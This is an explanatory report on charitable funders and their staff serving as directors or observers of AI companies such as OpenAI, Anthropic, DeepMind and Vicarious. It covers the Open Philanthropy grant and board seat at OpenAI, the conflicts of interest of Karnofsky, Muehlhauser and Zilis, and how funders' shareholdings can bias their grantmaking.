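# Philanthropic funders on the boards of AI companies: conflicts of interest, confidentiality and disclosure

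## Who funds AI companies for charitable reasons, and what a board seat involves

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or the loss of human control. Private donors have funded a good deal of this work. One of the largest is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a short official biography. Another donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

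Much of this charitable funding goes to researchers and nonprofits. Some has gone to companies that build AI, and in several cases the funder or one of its staff then joined the company's board. A funder-director is a company director who funds the company or its field for charitable reasons, works for such a funder, or owes the seat to one. The seat gives the funder's side a vote and an inside view of the company. It also puts the director under legal duties to the company, which can conflict with the reasons for wanting the seat.

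### Grants, investments and founders' donations

A grant is a gift for a stated purpose, and the funder gets no shares or claim on later profits. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states, "This grant is not an investment." OpenAI was then a nonprofit and had no shares to sell.

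An investment in an AI company can serve a charitable purpose if the investor donates the profit. In August 2012 Good Ventures LLC, Moskovitz's for-profit investment firm, led a $15 million funding round for Vicarious, a startup that was trying to reproduce the brain's powers of recognition in software. The firm promised to donate all its earnings to the Good Ventures Foundation, according to a Good Ventures press release (2012). Good Ventures' *Governance* states that the foundation itself makes grants, while associated entities make both grants and investments, so the same family's money can reach an AI company as a grant or as an investment.

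A funder's charitable purpose can also be to steer the company. Tallinn put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, hoping to turn the technology towards safety, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told the outlet. He led the $124 million first funding round of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff. Even then he had doubts, because another laboratory might speed up the AI race he was worried about.

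An investor with charitable motives still gains financially when the company grows, unlike a grantmaker without shares. Tallinn's Anthropic stake made him a billionaire, according to the title of Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). An investor can also lose shares bought for a cause. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried also backed work on AI risk, invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, the stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025), *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI*. Owning shares does not always bring a say in the company, either. Two charitable shareholders of Anthropic have signed irrevocable proxies, documents that give their votes to the chief executive, according to the company's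 stock-market filing, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

A founder's donation is legally similar to a grant, but the donor has usually helped to write the organisation's purpose and may feel entitled to make the organisation keep to the original plan. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it money and sat on its board. After leaving, he sued two other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, claiming that they had broken an agreement by turning the nonprofit towards for-profit business.

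### Directors and observers

A board of directors holds the final legal authority over an organisation. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and large transactions, and decides whether to raise money or sell the company, while managers do the daily work. A board acts by vote, so one director can question and object but can rarely block anything alone. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was one of four directors when he sat on Anthropic's board.

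A board's legal authority can also exceed its practical power. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part over safety. It reversed its decision after nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026).

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and early investors often negotiate the right to name one. Nonprofit boards usually choose their own new members, but a large donor may get a seat much as an investor would. Moskovitz described OpenAI's offer this way in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that giving seats to major "investors" is normal for a young organisation, and he remembered Altman's invitation to join in as relaxed. Moskovitz is an interested party, though he was well placed to know.

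A board observer has a contractual right to attend meetings and receive the board's papers, but cannot vote. Observers can usually speak. The company can normally ask them to leave while the board takes legal advice or discusses something in which the observer's sponsor has a stake. Observers generally do not owe the company a director's duties, so any promise of secrecy has to be in the contract. An observer gives a funder information and some informal influence, with less legal exposure than a board seat would.

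### What a director owes, and to whom

Fiduciary duties are a director's legal duties to act with care and to put the organisation's interests before their own or their sponsor's. Care means reading the board papers, asking questions and making informed decisions. Loyalty is the harder duty for a funder-director. A director nominated by an investor or donor owes the company the same loyalty as every other director and is not the nominator's delegate.

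An organisation's legal form determines what counts as its interest. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose and use its assets for that purpose. In the United States, the state attorney general, rather than a donor, usually has the power to enforce this duty. OpenAI's stated mission in 2017 was to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely, so a director who argued for delaying a dangerous system would have been acting within the role. The role became more complicated in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit entity. Until a restructuring in 2025, the nonprofit's directors controlled a business that had its own investors.

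Directors of an ordinary company serve the company for the long-term benefit of its shareholders. Courts give them wide discretion if they are well informed and have no personal stake in the decision. Directors can easily justify safety measures when an accident would bring lawsuits or drive customers away. Giving up profit purely for the good of outsiders would be harder to justify.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The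 law does not specify how much weight each should get, so one director can put safety ahead of revenue and another can disagree. Only stockholders with a large enough holding, not the public, can sue over how directors balance these interests. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors.

Shareholders who do not control a company are much freer than its directors. In December 2026 Tallinn, an Anthropic backer, told the BBC that AI training should pause (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). An Anthropic director would find it hard to say that in public.

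### Serving two principals

A principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts. A funder-director has two principals, the company and the funder who employs the director or arranged the seat. Suppose a board learns that a new model has failed a safety test and that managers want to release it anyway. The director may argue against the release, vote against it and press for more testing. The funder may be deciding whether to pay for independent tests of similar models, and the result would help it decide. A director employed by the funder would normally pass the result on, but as a director of the company they normally may not do so unless the company agrees.

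This is a conflict of interest, meaning a second interest or duty that could sway a decision a person is trusted to make for someone else. The second interest may be a salary, a shareholding, a friendship or a marriage. The conflict exists even if the person never gives in to it. One remedy is recusal, which means staying out of a discussion or vote because of the conflict. Recusal protects the decision, but the director still knows what they had already learned, and the funder has no say on the matters where it has most at stake.

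Board confidentiality is a director's duty not to reveal what they learn in that role. The duty comes from fiduciary law, board policy or a contract, and fiduciary law applies even to a director who has signed nothing. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal specified information. It can bind anyone who signs it, including observers, employees and the funder itself, and its wording determines what it covers and how long it lasts.

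Venture capitalists have for decades sat on company boards while also owing loyalty to their firms. Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital sat on Anthropic's board alongside Muehlhauser, and such seats are considered normal. Investors and companies often agree in writing what information a director may share with the firm. The comparison with charitable funders is limited because a venture firm and the company both want the shares to rise, while a charitable funder may want the company to slow down, support a law that would cost the company money, or fund research that helps its rivals make safer products.

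A public mission brings a company's interests closer to those of its charitable funders, but the two can still differ. In May 2026, Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director with close ties to Elon Musk, was asked in court whether her loyalties were divided between Musk and OpenAI. She answered that she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity", according to *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026). At a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission, that is close to what the law requires of a director. But two people can share this aim and still disagree about which company, or whose plan, serves it best. Whether or not they agree, a director must keep the board's information private.

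### The known cases

The table lists the roles by company and date. "Unconfirmed" marks a role or date that has no first-hand or established source.

| Person | Funder | Company | Role | Dates | Money given or invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Himself | DeepMind | Director | Exact dates unconfirmed; DeepMind began in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014 | Invested |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Himself, through Good Ventures LLC | Vicarious | Director | From August 2012; end date unconfirmed | Invested |
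| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | Director | 2017 to 2021 | Given |
| Shivon Zilis | Elon Musk, through work and family ties | OpenAI | Director | 2020 to 2023 | Given, by Musk |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy, his employer; Tallinn argued for his appointment | Anthropic | Director | Start date unconfirmed; left in 2024 | Invested, by Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Jaan Tallinn | Himself | Anthropic | Observer (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | Invested |

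Tallinn was a director of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. The Future of Life Institute's biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, calls him a former "investor director", the British term for a director whom investors appoint, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge also describes him as a former investor and director. His position at Anthropic is less clear. Semafor reported that he chose not to take a board seat, and neither that report nor the biography mentions an observer role.

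Moskovitz joined the Vicarious board as part of the 2012 investment, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others to develop image recognition* (2012). He has since written about watching many funding rounds as a board member, which suggests he served for some years. Karnofsky's dates come from Mathews and Goldman, and Open Philanthropy's account of the grant confirms the first date.

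Muehlhauser is the hardest to assign to a single funder. He worked for Open Philanthropy, and when Anthropic announced his successor, it gave his work there as the reason he left. But Tallinn had pressed for him to join the board, as "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". The EA Forum's entry on Anthropic lists Tallinn and Moskovitz among the first-round investors, but not Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser therefore sat on the board of a company in which his employer's main funder, Moskovitz, had invested separately.

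Zilis had her own standing at OpenAI, as a venture capitalist who had advised it since 2016, four years before she became a director. She was also an executive at Musk's companies while on the board, and had twins with him in 2021, which became public only the next year, according to Gold's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) and Hinchliffe. Musk had already left the board by then, and OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that she kept him informed of its decisions, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported. Her job and family tied her to a major donor, which makes her a funder-director whether or not Musk had any part in her appointment.

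## What Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board was for, and what it achieved

Open Philanthropy awarded the OpenAI grant in March 2017 and published its reasons the same month, after OpenAI's staff reviewed the text. That makes the grant the best-documented attempt to use charitable money to gain a say in AI safety.

### The terms and the reasoning

The grant was $10 million a year for three years. It was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on safety or on making its models more capable. As a director, Karnofsky would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member, whom the funder did not name. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and the funder responded with this larger proposal. Moskovitz remembered a casual invitation from Altman, so it is unclear which side first suggested a seat.

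Open Philanthropy expected the money to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It thought "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, might arrive within twenty years. If so, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Leading AI companies would determine whether safety researchers had good working conditions, and their attitude to safety would affect whether other scientists took it seriously. They would also help shape the policy debate. A funder working closely with one of these companies could influence all of this, while learning about the field and getting to know its leading researchers.

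Open Philanthropy wanted an organisation that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Few qualified, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It was unsure about Vicarious, which published much less about its work. This is surprising, because Moskovitz had joined the Vicarious board in 2012. Either the funder's staff did not know what he had learned as a director, or they did not feel free to use it in public.

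Open Philanthropy also saw its differences with OpenAI as a reason to get involved. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasized distributing AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 OpenAI expected to keep some technology private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement. But it expected new disagreements, and thought that two groups with similar values and different starting assumptions would have useful arguments.

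The grant was much larger than others Open Philanthropy had recommended in the field. Open Philanthropy explained that it would pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also thought that plans for ten or more years ahead were so unreliable that a close relationship with a leading laboratory was worth more than any single line of research.

Open Philanthropy was also comfortable with its share of OpenAI's income. It often hesitates to supply too much of a grantee's budget, because a grantee that depends on one donor answers mainly to that donor, and no other backer can correct the donor's bad advice. But a grantee with other backers can also ignore good advice more easily, and Open Philanthropy was seeking influence over an organisation that could probably manage without its money.

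### What Karnofsky planned to do, and how the funder would judge it

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, for all-staff and other meetings. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) where he saw promising work, for intensive analysis of the policy problems AI might cause, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups concerned about AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees.

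This plan relied on persuasion and included no fixed budget for safety, no test that a model had to pass before release, and no other commitment that an outsider could later check. Basic research can also make AI more capable as easily as it makes AI safer. The modest aims are understandable, because the plan was preliminary and OpenAI in 2017 was a research laboratory with few products to restrain, but they make it hard to tell whether the plan worked.

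Open Philanthropy said it would review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years. It wanted to know whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or had changed the funder's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far the two organisations agreed about risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing the risks of advanced AI, or whether the funder's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

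Open Philanthropy appears never to have published the answers. Its account of the grant still did not include them in July 2025, more than five years after the three-year term ended. Confidentiality could explain why it said nothing about particular board decisions, but not why it never told readers whether it had carried out the final review or whether its own views had changed. It would have been awkward to assess OpenAI's leaders frankly in public while Karnofsky was still a director, but he left the board in 2021.

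Karnofsky came closest to saying what the seat achieved in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said it had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He thought this had brought benefits, and he did not count the grant among the funder's worse ones. He gave no example of a decision that had gone differently because he was on the board.

### What the seat changed inside OpenAI

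A user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked what anyone knew about how Open Philanthropy had used its influence on the board. Moskovitz gave the main defence of the grant in that thread. He was unsure what he could legally share, and he pointed out that it is hard to show what any one director has changed. He wrote in general terms that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them.

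Moskovitz had discussed the matter with Karnofsky, so his description of what Karnofsky tried to do is probably accurate. But a director can raise concerns without persuading the board, and Moskovitz did not say which arguments Karnofsky won. Moskovitz also paid for the grant, which gives him a reason to remember it favorably.

Another commenter made a stronger claim on much weaker evidence. The commenter remembered "Ajeya", presumably Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra, saying that the seat had led to positive changes at OpenAI, but that she could not describe them "for NDA reasons". She reportedly did not think the decision had been a bad one.

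At most, Cotra's remark suggests that someone at Open Philanthropy believed the seat had done some good. It does not prove that the seat worked or that a contract keeps the details secret, though people sometimes treat it as proof of both. The commenter recalled the remark without giving its date or exact wording, and did not link to anything Cotra had written. Cotra was not an OpenAI director, and she worked for the organisation that had made the grant. The commenter also did not say who signed an agreement, what it covered or whether it still applied. "NDA" may have been loose shorthand for a director's ordinary duty of confidentiality.

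Some defenders of the grant point to OpenAI's public actions as results of it. In July 2023 the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years, and one forum user took this as a sign that the grant had worked. Another replied that OpenAI's computing power was growing so fast that the promised amount would be a tiny share of the total by 2027. Karnofsky had also left the board two years before the promise, which makes it harder to credit the grant. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the alignment work in 2024.

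The creation of the for-profit entity in 2019 would be a better test of what the seat achieved. It was the largest change to OpenAI's governance while Karnofsky was a director, and governance was one of the two subjects he had joined the board to oversee. What he argued is not public, but it would be a substantial achievement if he obtained stronger protections for the nonprofit's mission, and would show how little the seat could do if he objected and lost.

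### Whether the money sped OpenAI up

Critics of the grant weigh any gain from the board seat against the possibility that the $30 million helped OpenAI build powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. Open Philanthropy did not discuss this risk in its published reasoning.

Moskovitz thought many critics believed that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. He put the chance of that at effectively zero. After rereading messages from around 2016, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of the for-profit, or that the other early donors might have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed progress and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped it up.

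The critics in the thread mostly compared OpenAI instead with a version of itself that had less money or worse terms from investors. One likened AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of a really impressive model. On those invented numbers, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one success. For a laboratory that already has $100 million, the same $30 million raises the chance from 63% to 73%. The commenter accepted that the effect shrinks as other funding grows.

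Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He wrote that Vicarious had raised another round without a breakthrough, by reaching some smaller milestones and finding an investor who was excited by the story. OpenAI's original backers had also, in theory, promised up to $1 billion.

OpenAI's budget gives the critics some support. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its costs, which implies total spending of roughly $32 million. One yearly payment of $10 million would have covered nearly a third of that. Without it, OpenAI would have had to find the money elsewhere or do less, and Moskovitz's account depends on OpenAI finding it quickly. He was an experienced technology investor and so a good judge of that, but he was not neutral.

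Even if he is right about the fundraising, it is unclear whether the grant slowed OpenAI down or sped it up. The for-profit let OpenAI raise far larger sums, including $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, so the grant may have slowed OpenAI down by postponing that step. But it may also have sped OpenAI up by paying for the research that made it attractive to Microsoft. To find out, we would need to know what OpenAI would have cut in 2017 and 2018 without the grant, and how much its other donors would have agreed to pay.

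Other forum users think the endorsement mattered more than the money. A large grant from Open Philanthropy, and a director from its staff, suggested that people who worried about AI risk approved of OpenAI, and some of those people went to work there. One defender of the grant guessed that staff with such motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but added that most of them would have been at OpenAI without the grant. This commenter thought that making OpenAI noticeably more focused on alignment was still worth a tiny acceleration. Critics answered that the endorsement also protected OpenAI from public criticism by the people most likely to offer it. All of these are guesses, and nobody has published data that would test them.

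A critic estimated that the $30 million could instead have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, for about a decade at its 2017 budget or four years at its 2020 budget. Open Philanthropy did not strictly have to choose between this and the board seat, since it had more money than it was spending. But the estimate gives a sense of how much influence the seat had to provide to be worth $30 million.

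### How the seat passed to Helen Toner

Karnofsky stepped down in 2021, after his wife had helped to found Anthropic, a competitor. His seat had not ended automatically with the grant. If OpenAI received the payments on schedule, the last one covered the year to March 2020, and he stayed on the board for a year or more after the funding ran out.

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2021 that Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was joining its board. The company's website still listed Karnofsky among nine directors for a short time, then dropped him and added Toner. OpenAI (2021) presented her as an expert on AI policy and quoted Altman praising her emphasis on safety. It mentioned that she had advised policymakers and grantmakers while at Open Philanthropy, but did not describe her as Karnofsky's successor.

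Toner had worked under Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, and he reportedly invited her to take his place on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy had also provided $55 million to set up her new employer, the Georgetown centre. But she was not on Open Philanthropy's staff in 2021, and nothing suggests that she reported to it. She counts as a funder-director only if Karnofsky's invitation amounted to placing her on the board.

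In the terms it published, Open Philanthropy named Karnofsky personally and claimed no power to nominate a replacement. Karnofsky later described the arrangement to Patel, however, as "a board seat for Open Philanthropy for a few years", which suggests that the seat did in some sense belong to the funder temporarily.

Forum users who have looked into it think Open Philanthropy had no lasting right to the seat. In a 2024 discussion, *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, one was "reasonably confident" that the arrangement had never legally bound later boards, and another understood that there had been no formal Open Philanthropy seat since Karnofsky left. Elsewhere, a commenter who had contacted Open Philanthropy wrote that it had confirmed it no longer controlled the seat. These comments are weaker evidence than a copy of the agreement would be, but they fit the usual practice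 at nonprofits. Most likely, Karnofsky recommended Toner and the board was free to refuse her.

### Whether Open Philanthropy gave up the seat too easily

Some supporters of the original grant think the funder's real mistake was failing to keep the board seat. One forum commenter called the seat probably one of the AI safety community's most important assets, and was surprised that nobody seemed to have fought to keep it. On this view, $30 million was a reasonable price for a vote at what became a leading AI company, but losing the vote destroyed the value of the deal.

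The criticism is weaker if it refers to 2021. Karnofsky's conflict was a good reason for him to leave, and Toner, who replaced him, was a former colleague with similar concerns. Open Philanthropy might have asked for one of its current employees, but that person would have owed OpenAI the same loyalty and confidentiality as Toner did. The funder lost a formal partnership and a colleague with regular access to the company, but the board still included an advocate for its concerns for another two years.

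Open Philanthropy also had little to bargain with by then. In 2017 its yearly payment was a large part of OpenAI's budget, but after Microsoft's $1 billion investment, renewing at the same rate would have made little difference to the company's finances. Altman and the other directors could keep a safety-minded director if they valued one, but they no longer had a financial reason to let Open Philanthropy choose that person.

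Defenders of the funder add that one vote was never worth much, which is mostly true on a board of nine, where a director needs four allies to carry a decision. But three directors left during 2023 and were not replaced, and Toner was then one of the four who voted to dismiss Altman, as she recounted in a podcast reported by Fortune (2024). If an ally of Altman had held her seat, the six directors would have tied. The seat that Karnofsky had passed on to her had therefore become decisive, which no one could have planned in 2017. It was lost within days, when Toner left the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

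Open Philanthropy failed to secure a right to a board seat that would outlast the people involved. A nonprofit's bylaws can give an outside body the power to appoint a director, and a funder can ask for such a clause before it pays. It is doubtful that OpenAI would have agreed, since Altman's relaxed invitation does not suggest that it was prepared to give up a seat permanently. A permanent right would also have made Open Philanthropy look more responsible for OpenAI's conduct, which it was wary of with any grantee. Still, if it wanted lasting influence, the time to ask was 2017, when OpenAI had more use for the money.

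## Conflicts of interest, and what was done about them

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board after his wife helped found a competitor. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board because of his other job, and Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that he would not personally profit from them. All three conflicts were real, but some of the remedies fixed much more than others.

### Karnofsky's family ties

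In its 2017 account of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano and her brother Dario. Both researchers were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy while they lived with him, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Moskovitz has also thanked Daniela Amodei for getting Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with the donors, Moskovitz and his wife.

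Readers of the disclosure could see that people who advised Open Philanthropy on AI worked for OpenAI, which it was funding, and could discount its praise of OpenAI's researchers. But the disclosure did not change who made the decision. The friendships were also useful, because they gave Karnofsky far more knowledge of OpenAI than most donors have of a grantee.

The conflict grew after Karnofsky joined the board. His wife, Daniela Amodei, went to work at OpenAI, and she and her brother both became vice-presidents. Karnofsky was then helping to supervise the chief executive they worked under. Recusal could have dealt with votes on their pay or promotion, but it is not publicly known whether he ever recused himself.

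Recusal could not have dealt with the conflict that arose in late 2020, when the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman reported that the group left partly because it thought OpenAI under Altman was neglecting safety research in favor of commercial products. Karnofsky had joined the board to oversee safety, and his wife was now on one side of a dispute about it. If he agreed with her, Altman could attribute that to the marriage. Once Anthropic existed, most of what OpenAI's board discussed, from research plans to fundraising, would also have been useful to her company.

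Karnofsky may have stayed on OpenAI's board until September 2021, about nine months after his wife left to start a rival. If he had left when she did, he would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have lost one of its two directors responsible for safety and governance just as a group of safety-minded staff was leaving.

Karnofsky still had a conflict at Open Philanthropy, which funded research and policy work that could help or hurt Anthropic. He told readers that he had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, and he often mentioned the marriage at the start of meetings. He also said that she had made a pledge, not legally binding, to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, and had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares.

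In 2023 Karnofsky began to explore safety standards that AI companies would at first apply to themselves. A forum user objected that companies can design self-regulation to look helpful in order to keep governments away, and that a person with a conflict of interest can go along with this without noticing. Karnofsky replied that he was only giving advice, that company employees would be advising on the standards anyway, and that he might still decide he could not work in this area. He continued the work and spent the next year promoting commitments to pause AI development if companies lacked adequate protections.

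Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff on 29 April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, presented the move as a continuation of his work on AI risk and did not mention his marriage. Karnofsky, however, explained that he no longer did much grantmaking but that people were unsure whether he still influenced grants, a particular problem for someone married to the president of an AI company. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's own board, at least for a time, so he had not fully separated from the funder.

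Karnofsky's move from a funder to a policy institute raised a new concern. One reader guessed that he was among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI, and asked whether his wife would sell her shares. He replied that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important votes, and that he could not claim to be impartial about his wife's company even if she owned none of it. He added that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he supported would probably reduce the shares' value.

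He was right that the marriage would still be a reason for bias after a sale. But Daniela Amodei's holding is a second reason, and it was worth about $20 billion when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic. The company did not announce the appointment, but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman after he updated his LinkedIn profile. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models, and reports to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder.

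The job made his position easier to understand, because nobody expects an employee to be neutral about an employer. It also moved the conflict inside the company. A strict policy could delay products and cost his family money, and colleagues may find it awkward to overrule the president's husband. He also has his own stake. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing counts about 264,500 options and stock units held by Daniela Amodei's spouse. At the $83 offer price, they would be worth up to $22 million, less whatever he must pay to exercise the options.

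### Muehlhauser's two jobs

Anthropic announced Muehlhauser's departure in May 2024, in the same statement that announced the appointment of Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. According to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, Muehlhauser had decided to step down "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy", which suggests he was short of time. Muehlhauser himself said that the seat conflicted with his grantmaking on AI policy. Both explanations can be true, but Anthropic's did not mention the conflict.

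Suppose one policy group wants the government to license powerful models, another prefers voluntary testing, and both ask Open Philanthropy for money. As an Anthropic director, Muehlhauser might know which unreleased models licensing would delay and what the delay would cost the company. He could not properly use that information to choose between the groups, but he could not forget it. Opponents of a law could also complain that an Anthropic director had paid for the campaign behind it, which would hurt the grantees even if he had been fair.

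Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, did not accept that there was a conflict. He argued that something might be very wrong at Anthropic if one of its directors could not support strong regulation, or if the company thought such support looked bad. He is partly right, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a director could support a costly safety law without being disloyal to it. But his argument does not address the confidential information, or how the arrangement would look to a legislator.

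Another commenter doubted that the two roles conflicted much in practice. The commenter argued that Open Philanthropy funded little direct policy work, and that most of what it did support, such as the science of testing models and funding for the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic also favored. The commenter thought the board seat was the more important job and that Open Philanthropy could easily have found someone else to make the grants.

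Muehlhauser knew the grants better than this critic. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, which he posted under his forum username, he complained of growing misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's team funded and why, especially on AI. If the grants did mostly match Anthropic's positions, the appearance of a conflict would be worse, because a charity would seem to be paying to promote the company's preferred policies.

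Critics also asked why Open Philanthropy did not put someone else in Muehlhauser's seat. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) reported a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy could choose the director until the trust took over, and said that giving up the seat seemed a bad decision. TIME then reported that the trust chose one of the five directors, and would choose two from July 2024 and three from November. Forum users worked out that Muehlhauser's seat was due to pass to the trust in July, and Stein-Perlman accepted that this explained why nobody had bothered to replace him. Kreps had taken a different seat, which the trust already controlled.

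By resigning, Muehlhauser gave up his vote about two months early, so the timetable is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy threw away a lasting source of power. But the trust would not necessarily choose someone with his concerns. By April 2026 the outside directors who had joined since he left were Kreps, Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. None of the four had made a career in AI safety. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors were now a majority.

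Two of the trust's own members had left for similar reasons. Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Each resignation was sensible, but within about six months Anthropic's governing bodies had lost three people with a background in AI risk, all because of other work on AI policy. People who know enough about AI safety to be useful on a board often do such work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

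### How shares can affect a funder's grants

A funder that owns part of an AI company may gain or lose money from the grants it makes. It might pay an outside laboratory to test the company's models, support a journalist who investigates the company, or fund a group that advises legislators on new rules. If any of these grantees finds a serious problem, the company may have to delay a product, and its shares may fall.

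A funder's loss on its shares can be much larger than its grant. If a funder owns 1% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion, its stake is worth $15 billion, and a 2% fall in the share price costs it $300 million. An investor thinking about that loss would see a $5 million grant for safety testing very differently from a charity thinking only about the public.

Owning shares in a company is more likely to bias a funder's small judgments than to make it turn down a good proposal simply to protect those shares. A grantmaker may find a critic's tone unhelpful, ask for more evidence, or decide that a cooperative project with the company would achieve more. Each of these judgments can be reasonable, so neither the grantmaker nor an outsider can easily tell when money has influenced the decision. Applicants who know what the donor owns may also soften their plans in advance.

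Shares in one company can also make a funder look too keen to investigate that company's rivals. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. This connection gives OpenAI an easy way to question Redwood's findings, though it does not mean they were wrong.

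Besides owning shares in Anthropic, Moskovitz was a board observer there, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. In early 2025 he and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit, so that they would not personally profit from selling the shares. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put the stake at $500 million and described the recipient as a vehicle for reinvesting the returns.

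The stake has since become far more valuable. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, so if the $500 million figure dates from about then, the couple held a little over 0.8% of the company. That percentage would have been worth about $12.5 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation in the public offering. Their stake was probably worth less, because Anthropic issued many new shares in between. The New York Times reported only that the stake would be worth billions.

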